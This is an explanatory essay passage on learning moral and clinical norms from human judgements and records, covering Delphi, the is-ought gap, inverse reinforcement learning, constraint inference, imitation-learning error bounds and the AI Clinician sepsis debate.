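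The researchers looked for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 social identities, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the roughly 8,000 statements, and 6.1% of those about socioeconomic groups. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the rejections may therefore have occurred because the first wording can also be read as a claim about how the world is. Delphi's coverage of other cultures was also uneven. It labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

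Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from many people's judgements reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. They follow the philosopher John Rawls's early proposal to look for common patterns in people's judgements about cases. Rawls later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgements, and the researchers accept this. For an improved version, Delphi+, they selected user questions that Delphi had answered wrongly in a public demonstration and paid crowd workers to label them. Errors on the human rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Although the crowd workers supplied the answers, the researchers chose which mistakes to correct.

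In *A word on machine ethics*, a rebuttal to the first version of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole task of predicting moral verdicts from text, as well as to the system's performance. The journal article on Delphi presents the system as a description of what some people think and does not endorse their judgements. Users can easily forget this because Delphi's output reads "it's wrong", when the training data support something closer to "these workers would probably call it wrong". Whether anybody's judgement can establish what is right is a separate question.

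### The public and the experts

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give several reasons to include the public. People outside medicine may have valid concerns that experts overlook, and they pay for public hospitals. A hospital that ignores their values may also lose their support. Expertise in one subject also doesn't always carry over to another. Freedman and colleagues note that medical training does not seem especially helpful for deciding how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

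Experts have the advantage when the answer depends on facts that most people don't know, such as how long a transplanted kidney is likely to last. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that the public can be ignorant, confused or biased, and propose to correct for it. Researchers would give participants different amounts of information, measure how their judgements change, and train a system to predict what people would say if they were informed and impartial. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg regard this as helping people to apply their own standards, since most people agree that ignorance and prejudice should not decide who gets a kidney. But someone has to choose what information to provide and what counts as a bias, and those choices could reintroduce the experts' values.

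Whose judgements a system should learn from depends on the norm. The public has a reasonable claim to influence how a health service shares out scarce organs, because anyone may need one and some people have to go without. But public opinion is a poor guide to whether a competent patient may refuse a blood transfusion, because most people would never refuse one themselves, and the norm exists partly to protect people whose choices the majority would not make.

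### Keeping the disagreement

Whoever the judges are, developers can store every vote instead of only the winner. Let $q$ be the probability that a model assigns to the majority's answer in the dialysis case. If training uses all the votes, the average penalty under a standard loss function is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$, the true level of support. If training uses the majority label from panels of five, the best value is 0.68, and with panels of 101 it is 0.98. The larger panels would teach the model to be almost certain about a question that divides people 60 to 40.

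Proportions alone don't show who disagrees or why. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a separate model for each participant, built from features that people recognise as reasons. A doctor could then see how many colleagues or members of the public would decide differently, and why. Their website also lets participants toss a coin instead of choosing a patient, so that indifference isn't recorded as a preference. Anderson and Anderson suggest a simpler addition to GenEth, a degree of certainty for each clause of a rule, based on the size of the majority behind its training cases.

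A system can also act on the disagreement. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) applies an economists' model of varied preferences to survey data from the Duke University group that ran the kidney studies. One simple option is to break each tie with the ranking of a randomly drawn participant. In the 60–40 choice between the younger drinker and the older patient, each would sometimes get the kidney. This may be fair when two patients have similar claims, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to respect a refusal of treatment, because the patient's rights would depend on which participant was drawn.

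## Why conduct alone does not settle the norm

Suppose a hospital had solved every problem described so far, so that its records were unlimited, matched the patients it would treat, left nobody out and included what all kinds of people thought of each decision. The hospital could then predict exactly what its clinicians would do. It still couldn't conclude that they were right to do it, and it couldn't always tell from their choices what they were trying to achieve.

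### From "is" to "ought"

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes two ways to give a machine values. Mimetic alignment imitates what people do, prefer or say. Anchored alignment ties the machine's behaviour to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty, health or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored machine would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

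Their objection to mimetic alignment is the is-ought gap, an idea that goes back to David Hume. A valid argument can't put anything into its conclusion that its premises lack, so premises that only describe the world can't yield a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. A medical example would be:

- Premise: Doctors at this hospital usually transfuse patients who refuse blood.
- Conclusion: Doctors ought to transfuse patients who refuse blood.

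Even if the doctors always acted this way, it would not follow that they should. Appealing to opinion instead doesn't help, because "most people approve of what the doctors do" is also a description.

The best-known illustration is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Tay's behaviour could be explained as a sampling problem, since it learned from the wrong people, so a second example from Kim and colleagues makes the point better. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing considerate pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, the same method might have produced what they call a "demon wheelchair". The designers got a good result because they could already tell considerate pedestrians from inconsiderate ones, knowledge that didn't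 come from the wheelchair's observations.

### "Machines should have our values"

An argument from the values people display to the values machines ought to have becomes valid if we add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept this but dispute the premise. In 2018 they argued that most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would cheat too, and that the premise is self-defeating because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, add that whole societies have practised and condoned slavery.

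These replies work against copying everything, but a defender could instead propose copying only the values that people hold after careful thought. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), the journal version of the argument, also covers this narrower premise, though it drops the terms "mimetic" and "anchored" and contrasts machine learning with logic-based systems. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson concede that the added premise closes the gap, then ask what facts could justify it. If the defender offers only facts, there is the same gap between those facts and the premise, and any moral reason the defender offers did not come from observing people.

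This is correct, but it shows only that somebody has to defend the premise. Every moral argument, including those for anchored values, eventually relies on a claim that facts alone don't support. Some versions of the premise are also much easier to defend than others. The claim that machines should copy whatever we do can't be defended, but there is some case for having a hospital's adviser follow what its ethics committee would decide after a full discussion, since the committee answers for its decisions.

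Gabriel (2020) offers another defence in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, arguing that the main task is to find fair principles that people with widely differing moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find true ones. Whether people endorse a principle is a fact about them, so his approach also needs a moral premise, roughly that fair agreement gives a principle authority. But two people who disagree about transfusions might both accept that premise.

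### Do carefully chosen examples escape the objection?

MedEthEx and GenEth learned from cases that ethicists had thought about and answered, not from records of conduct. Anderson and Anderson defend this choice by citing the philosopher W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are "the data of ethics", much as observations are the data of natural science.

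In their 2019 paper, Kim and colleagues consider two readings of this defence. The first is that experts' convictions tend to be right. Nobody can check that without an independent way of knowing what is right, and anyone who had one could program it directly. The second, which is closer to Ross's own view, is that rightness is a property careful people can perceive, roughly as they perceive that a contradiction can't be true. This reading avoids the gap because it doesn't derive norms from natural facts. Kim and colleagues find such a property mysterious and note that the theory gives little guidance when thoughtful experts disagree. The 2021 paper cites experiments in which irrelevant factors swayed professional ethicists about as much as they swayed everyone else.

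These worries about the quality of expert labels are serious, but they are separate from the is-ought objection, which applies or not depending on what a label means. "An ethicist said that the doctor should accept this refusal" is a description, and no norm follows from it, whereas "the doctor should accept this refusal" is already a norm, though a very narrow one. A system that learns from labels that are norms infers a general norm from norms about single cases. It may generalise badly, as GenEth's first rule did when there was a person in the road, but scientists run the same risk when they generalise from observations.

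Kim and colleagues come close to accepting this. They write that the wheelchair's designers avoided the fallacy by applying ethical principles when choosing the training set. They also call it reasonable to show machines only behaviour that the trainers consider ethical, as long as the trainers formulate and justify their principles.

That condition may be too strict. Kim and colleagues (2021) argue that learning ethical principles from examples would be circular, because somebody needs principles to judge whether the examples are good. But people are often surer about a case than about any principle that would explain it. A clinician can give reasons for accepting the refusal in the antibiotic case (the patient understands the consequences, nobody has pressured him, and his beliefs are long-standing) without a general theory of when a refusal is binding. The reasoning would be circular only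 if the label's sole support were the rule learned from it.

Independent principles are still useful for catching errors that all the judges share. For example, people judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly, a bias that Kim and colleagues listed in 2018. If ethicists share this bias, they will tend to mark down a doctor who respected a patient's refusal of treatment if the patient then died. Every label could be biased towards treatment, and agreement among the judges would not reveal it.

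The objection therefore applies fully to raw records, but much less to examples chosen because the decisions were right. A hospital can't turn its records into such examples by labelling them "approved decisions", because approval doesn't show that a decision was right. Courts approved the transfusions in Madrid for years. Someone has to judge whether each decision was right, and few hospitals could do this for more than a small part of their records.

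Kim and colleagues instead propose a hybrid in which observation supplies facts but never norms. Suppose an ambulance driver wants to use the siren on every trip to save time. Applying their principle means asking whether the siren would still save time if every ambulance driver did the same, which a survey of motorists can help answer. They briefly explain why they find their principles reasonable but don't try to defend them in detail, so a hospital that adopted the hybrid would still have to justify the principles itself.

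### What a clinician wants and how she errs

A hospital might settle for a more modest aim: a system that works out what its clinicians value and pursues that without their mistakes, instead of copying their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring values from behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to identify them.

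Suppose a clinician offers intensive care to every patient whose true chance of survival is at least 40%, and recommends comfort care to the rest. She may judge the chances correctly and believe that a chance below 40% doesn't justify the suffering intensive care causes. Or she may underestimate every chance by half and believe that intensive care is worthwhile at 20% or above. A patient with a 40% chance then seems to her to have a 20% chance, so she makes the same recommendations.

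Let $s$ be the true chance of survival, $k$ the fraction of it that she perceives, and $c$ the smallest chance that she considers worth the suffering. She offers intensive care when

$$k s \ge c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s \ge \frac{c}{k}$$

We can infer only the ratio $c/k = 0.4$ from her choices. In the first explanation $c = 0.4$ and $k = 1$, and in the second $c = 0.2$ and $k = 0.5$. More records would make the estimate of the ratio more precise but would not determine $c$ and $k$ separately. For a patient with a 30% chance of survival, a system that applied the clinician's values without her errors would recommend comfort care under the first explanation and intensive care under the second.

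Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general. They call whatever turns a person's aims into actions a planner, and it includes all of the person's biases. If $R$ is a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how well it serves the person's aims, and $p$ is the planner, then the observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Some of the explanations that fit are absurd:

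| What the clinician wants | How she chooses | Does it fit her record? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit | Yes |
| To do exactly what she does | She always succeeds | Yes |
| The opposite of what she does | She always picks the worst option by her own standards | Yes |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific way to rule out absurd ones, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Each explanation in the table needs only the clinician's policy and a few extra lines. A realistic account also has to describe her biases in detail, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours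 the absurd explanations. It can't even establish whether a person wants something or its opposite, since reversing both the aims and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program.

The result depends on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, and there is no agreed definition of one. It also relies on the conjecture that realistic accounts must be complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove.

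### Assumptions that make inference possible

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

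The most common one in practice is that people pursue their aims well, apart from random slips. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes this precise. If $\xi$ is a whole course of action and $R(\xi)$ its total reward, the probability that the person chooses it is

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the courses of action available. Better courses are more likely, but worse ones still happen. Researchers continue to build on this model, for example in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). Applied to the clinician, it would conclude that she considers a 40% chance to be the smallest worth the suffering. That is a definite answer, but it is wrong if she halves every chance, because halving is a systematic error and the model allows only for random ones.

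Other researchers write specific biases into the model, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the person's aims. This works only for biases that someone thought to include. The hospital could also ask the clinician to estimate each patient's chance of survival before she decides. If her estimates average half the true survival rate, the second explanation looks right. But her estimates are behaviour too, so the hospital has to assume that she reports them honestly and acts on them, and that a wrong estimate is a mistake rather than an expression of her values. Hardly anyone would dispute these assumptions here, but they do not come from the records.

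Examining how a decision-maker works can sometimes help to identify the aim behind a decision, though nobody can yet examine a clinician in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and stays in the game. Her play fits two opposite aims. She may want to win and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell from its code whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest.

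### Inferring what people refuse to do

In much of the later work, researchers assume that the goal is known and look only for constraints, which are things the person never does even when they would serve the goal. This suits medicine, where many norms are prohibitions. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers generally assume that the goal is observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, but these methods avoid it by assuming the goal instead of inferring it from behaviour.

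Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model. A ban removes some courses of action from the sum $Z$, which makes each remaining one more probable. If the ban removes a fraction $m$ of the behaviour expected without it, and none of the $N$ demonstrations breaks it, the demonstrations become

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right)^{N}$$

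times as likely. The best candidate is therefore the ban that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything that somebody did.

Without limits, this method would ban everything that nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry prevent that by adding one simple ban at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another option, which is to subtract a penalty for each added constraint.

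In a test on simulated agents crossing a nine-by-nine grid, the method identified several real constraints from 100 demonstrations but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, many of the bans the method inferred did not exist.

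They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method had learned the walkers' goal from earlier walks without the obstacle, and it correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle of the room. It missed some blocked squares and marked three free squares as blocked.

The method also works only if every demonstration respects the constraint. If one doctor in a thousand breaks a rule, the learned constraints will leave that rule out. That is a serious weakness in a hospital, where clinicians make mistakes and sometimes break rules for good reasons.

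### Constraints from intensive-care records

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) applies constraint inference to mechanical ventilation and to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis patients often receive vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A typical dose is 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality.

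The researchers first examined an existing system trained by reinforcement learning, which searches for the decisions that score highest on a stated goal. It recommended dangerous doses far more often than doctors did:

| | Doctors | Existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Dose changes by more than 0.75 between two time points | 2.45% | 21.00% |

The Constraint Transformer tries to learn the unstated limits that doctors observe when treating patients. Because it cannot experiment on patients, it trains a model of how they respond and uses it to generate courses of treatment that might break those limits. It then learns to give these a higher penalty than the treatments in the records. It considers each patient's history as well as the current readings, because doctors may give different doses to two patients with the same readings but different histories. It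 then trains a policy that pursues the medical goal, which experts supplied, while keeping the total penalty below a threshold.

Fang and colleagues report that this reduced the probability of unsafe doses and sudden changes to zero. If they counted unsafe doses by the thresholds in the table, the policy is stricter than the doctors it learned from, who sometimes exceeded those thresholds. Some of those high doses may have been mistakes, but others may have been right for a particular patient, since Fang and colleagues say that the lethal dose varies between patients.

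They also report an 8.85% improvement over the existing system on a measure based on survival. To calculate it, they take equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and rank them by how close the policy's dose is to the doctor's. The score is the share of survivors in the closer half. A higher score doesn't show that the policy would save anyone. Suppose the patients who died were sicker and received 0.8, while the survivors received 0.1. A policy of giving everybody 0.1 would get a perfect score, even if the sicker patients would have died sooner on that dose.

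### A dose that nobody exceeds

Suppose the clinicians at a hospital never exceed a certain dose in 300 recorded treatment episodes. They may have a rule against it, or no patient may have needed more. The records look the same in both cases, but the difference matters when a patient arrives who needs more.

Assume that 1% of episodes would call for a higher dose, and that without a rule the clinicians would give it. By the formula for missing a kind of case, the chance of 300 episodes without one is then

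$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

With a rule, the chance is 1. If the rule and its absence seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that there is a rule becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.049} \approx 0.95$$

Scobee and Sastry's formula expresses the same evidence as a likelihood ratio. With $m = 0.01$ and $N = 300$, the records are about 20 times as likely if the rule exists than if it does not. Their method initially treats all candidate constraints as equally likely, as does *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

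The 95% depends almost entirely on the 1%, and the hospital may have no idea whether that figure is right:

| Episodes that would call for a higher dose | Chance of 300 without one if there is no rule | Probability of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.049 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.741 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 0.970 | 51% |
| None | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the clinicians' restraint is no evidence of a rule. If the hospital considers 1%, 0.1% and "none" equally likely, the probability of a rule is 63%. More records could not raise it above 75%, because they could never rule out that the higher dose is never needed.

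The hospital can't estimate the 1% by counting high doses, because there are none. It could borrow a figure from a hospital without such a rule, if the patients there are similar. Better still, it could look for patients whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low at the highest dose anyone gave. If clinicians knew the pressure was still too low and did not raise the dose, something kept them from raising it.

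Whatever limits doses at the hospital might not be a norm. Scobee and Sastry count an action as constrained if it is either prohibited or impossible, so a speed limit and a weak engine are both constraints. The hospital's infusion pumps may be unable to deliver higher doses. The quickest way to find out is to ask the clinicians or read the dosing protocol. If the protocol forbids higher doses, the hospital has found its rule, but it still has to decide whether the rule is right for a patient who will die without a higher dose.

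## How errors grow when a system imitates a course of treatment

A doctor treating sepsis may change the vasopressor dose every hour, and each dose affects the blood pressure she sees an hour later. A system that takes over these decisions therefore affects its own later inputs. If it gives too little at 3 a.m., at 4 a.m. it has to treat a patient whose blood pressure is lower than the doctor would have allowed. The examples it learned from may include no similar case, because the doctor's decisions kept her patients out of that state.

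Suppose a system copies the doctor's hourly decisions and departs from what she would have done 1% of the time. Over a 48-hour stay, the chance of at least one departure is

$$1 - 0.99^{48} \approx 0.38$$

So about 38% of stays leave the demonstrated path at least once. Many of these departures may be harmless. But the hospital measured the 1% rate in situations that the doctor's decisions had led to, and the rate may be much higher after a departure. The system causes this form of sample skew itself when it leaves the demonstrated path.

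### What one slip can cost

Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result. Let $T$ be the number of decisions, and let each one cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average rate at which the learned policy $\pi$ departs from the expert's policy $\pi^*$ in the situations that the expert reaches. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

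$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

In outline, the system incurs no extra cost until it first departs from what the expert would have done. The chance that the first departure comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the departure rate at that step. In the worst case, the system never recovers and incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. The $\varepsilon_t$ sum to $T\varepsilon$, so the extra cost is at most $T$ times that, or $T^2\varepsilon$.

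For a 48-hour stay and a 1% departure rate, the bound is 23 hours' worth of harm. If the rate is the same every hour and the system never recovers, the average is about 10 hours, because a late departure leaves little time for harm. If each departure affected only its own hour, the average would be 0.48 hours. Doubling the stay to 96 hours would raise the average to about 35 hours without recovery, but only to 0.96 hours if each departure affected only its own hour.

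Some tasks do behave this way. Suppose a drug is due every second hour, and the system decides whether to give it by checking whether it gave a dose in the previous hour. One slip puts every later dose in the wrong hour until a second slip restores the timetable. Ross and colleagues give a formula for a prediction task with this structure. With a 1% chance of a slip each hour, the formula gives an average of 8.8 wrong hours out of 48.

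### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the examples, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After several rounds the examples include the situations that follow the system's own slips, together with the actions that put them right.

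The guarantee depends on how much damage a single mistake can do. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and now measure $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the learned policy reaches. Compare a policy that hands over to the expert after step $t$ with one that hands over a step earlier. They differ only in who acts at step $t$, so their expected costs differ by at most $u$ times the departure rate at that step. Adding these differences over all $T$ steps gives

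$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

With $u = 2$, the bound for the 48-hour stay falls from 23 to 0.96. DAgger adds a constant to this bound and needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. It also assumes that a single policy can match the expert's answers in all the situations the learner visits. If one wrong dose can cause irreversible harm, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

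Step 2 is the larger obstacle in medicine, because a hospital can't let a system underdose patients in order to collect corrections. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a car-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where mistakes harm no one.

### When plain copying is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning often does better on long tasks than the quadratic bound suggests. Over 48-hour stays, an hourly departure rate of 1% could mean that up to 48% of stays contain one departure each, or that 1% of stays contain nothing but departures. The older argument has to allow for the first possibility, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the share of stays that contain any departure.

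They do this with the logarithmic loss, which many systems already use. At each step the penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Added up over a stay, the penalties measure how probable the policy made the expert's whole sequence of decisions. Suppose the learner chooses from a set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's own, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. With $n$ recorded stays and probability at least $1-\delta$, the extra cost is at most

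$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total cost of a stay. The number of steps doesn't appear. For a policy that is a list of conditions over 20 yes-or-no features, keeping the extra cost below 5% of $R$ with 99% confidence takes about 4,400 stays, whether they last 48 hours or 480. If every hour adds its own cost, however, $R$ grows with the length of the stay and so does the bound.

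Clinicians are unlikely to meet these conditions. Two doctors may treat the same patient differently, and one doctor may not be consistent from week to week. When the expert's choices vary, halving the error can take four times as many stays, and the number of stays needed can again grow with the square of their length. Foster and colleagues prove that asking the expert more questions doesn't in general remove this difficulty. The length penalty can also return if no policy in the set matches the expert. Such a mismatch is probably normal in hospitals, because doctors act on things that the record leaves out.

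### Doses on a continuous scale

A system can copy a doctor's decision to transfuse exactly, but it will almost never match a dose exactly and can only try to come close. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that imitation can go far more wrong with continuous actions, such as doses, than with discrete choices. Even when the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly and the expert's actions change smoothly with the situation, a smooth, deterministic copy can make errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For comparison, a dosing error that grew by 10% an hour would be 97 times as large after 48 hours.

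The proof involves two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps her own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are too few to show which system the learner is dealing with. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, doing nothing led to larger errors than behaviour cloning at first, but smaller ones in the end.

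The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's records, including inverse reinforcement learning, but there are ways around it. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, and differences between patients may supply some of that range. Robots also do better when they commit to several actions at a time, though in intensive care this would mean fixing several doses in advance without checking the patient in between. If the system being controlled is itself unstable, demonstrations alone may not be enough for any method.

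These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that patients resemble them. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking figure, whose actions are also continuous, and found that longer walks caused no extra loss. But it would be rash to assume the same of longer treatment for septic shock.

### Copying a sign of the decision

A system can also fail because it has learned the wrong reason for the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a system that learns to drive from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, the system can learn to brake when the brake light is on. That rule predicts the recorded driving very well, because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. On the road, the system doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is still off. A second system that can't see the dashboard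 has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the fault, since the light and the braking go together there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one system received the car's recent positions and the other did not:

| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
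| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Although the collision counts varied a lot, the system with more information drove worse, even though it predicted the driver's actions better. Recent positions show what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing the same thing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

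The same mistake can easily happen in intensive care. Suppose a doctor and the family of a dying patient agree that more treatment would only prolong his suffering, and nobody records the conversation in a field the system reads. The doctor stops ordering blood tests and, some hours later, stops the vasopressor. In the records, a long gap since the last blood test then predicts the end of treatment. The system learns to stop the drug after such a gap, and it does well on held-out records because a conversation preceded the gap in those cases too. Then a laboratory backlog produces the same gap for a patient who wants to live, and the system recommends withdrawing the drug.

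Bedside impressions cause a similar problem. A doctor may raise the dose several times because the patient looks worse than the readings suggest. The record includes the rising doses but not the reason for them, so a system that imitates the doctor learns that one increase should follow another.

De Haan and colleagues train a single network to act on any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset the expert actually relies on. To find it, they either ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or let the candidate policies act and compare the results. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need to question the expert, but it requires control over the state in which each trial begins. A hospital can't try out candidate policies on patients or choose how ill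 they are on arrival.

The system can still ask a doctor whether a missing blood test is a reason to stop a vasopressor. Her answer would show that it isn't, but wouldn't reveal the real reason, which came from the conversation with the family. The hospital's inputs don't include that conversation, whereas the pedestrian in the driving example was visible in the picture. The system can't learn the real reason until somebody starts recording it.

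### Judging a new policy from old records

Researchers who want to improve on doctors' decisions, rather than copy them, can't safely test a new policy on patients without some evidence that it works. They therefore estimate its results from records of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls this off-policy evaluation.

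The simplest method is to find patients who happened to receive exactly what the new policy recommends and see how they fared. If the policy agrees with the doctors 90% of the time at each step, and the disagreements are independent, the share of 20-step records that follow it throughout is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

For 48 steps the share is 0.6%. Importance sampling is a more general version that gives each record a weight:

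$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the doctors took in state $s_t$, and each factor is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of choosing it. If the new policy recommends only one action in each state, a single disagreement with the doctors makes the whole weight zero.

Short records are also more likely to remain. With 90% agreement at each step, a four-step record has a 66% chance of matching throughout, over five times the chance for a 20-step record. The evaluation therefore depends largely on patients who left intensive care quickly.

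In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured the effect with a sepsis policy that chose doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Only 167 patients could be used to evaluate even a policy that always recommended the doctors' most common choice. With one standard form of importance sampling, the policy that seemed best was never to give either treatment, because the only patients left in the calculation had needed neither.

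Other researchers had plotted mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality is usually lowest where the difference is zero, but this doesn't show that the policy is right, because Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. As with Fang and colleagues' survival score, a policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match the doses given to survivors, who were less ill to begin with.

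In one case, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The learner had no data on what happens to them without treatment, and rated that untried option above aggressive treatment, which had a poor record.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* in 2018. They trained it on intensive-care records from one American hospital and tested it on about 79,000 admissions to 128 others. It sorted patients' readings into 750 states and, every four hours, chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with 90-day survival as its goal. Using importance sampling, they estimated the value of its policy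 at 84.5 and that of the doctors' at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses had been close to its recommendations, but Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski himself, found this comparison unreliable.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the AI Clinician's results. Komorowski's team describes and answers the criticisms in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). In most of the critics' runs, giving no drugs scored better than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this estimate is biased because it uses only the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI Clinician did not benefit from the same bias, since it recommended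 more vasopressor than doctors gave.

The reply rules out the crudest form of the bias, but it doesn't show that the patients who matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were typical. Komorowski and colleagues also defend the system's safety by noting that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the system would recommend a treatment doctors never use. It gives less support to the safety of a sequence of recommendations, because two independent choices that doctors each make 5% of the time would occur together in only one record in 400.

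Other points in the dispute favour the AI Clinician's designers. The critics had built their own model from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, so their results are weak evidence of whether others could reproduce the original. Komorowski and colleagues also had good reason to aim for survival instead of a target blood pressure, because treatments that improve short-term readings can worsen survival. They accept that four-hour steps are coarse and describe the system as nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly.

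### Sepsis policies since then

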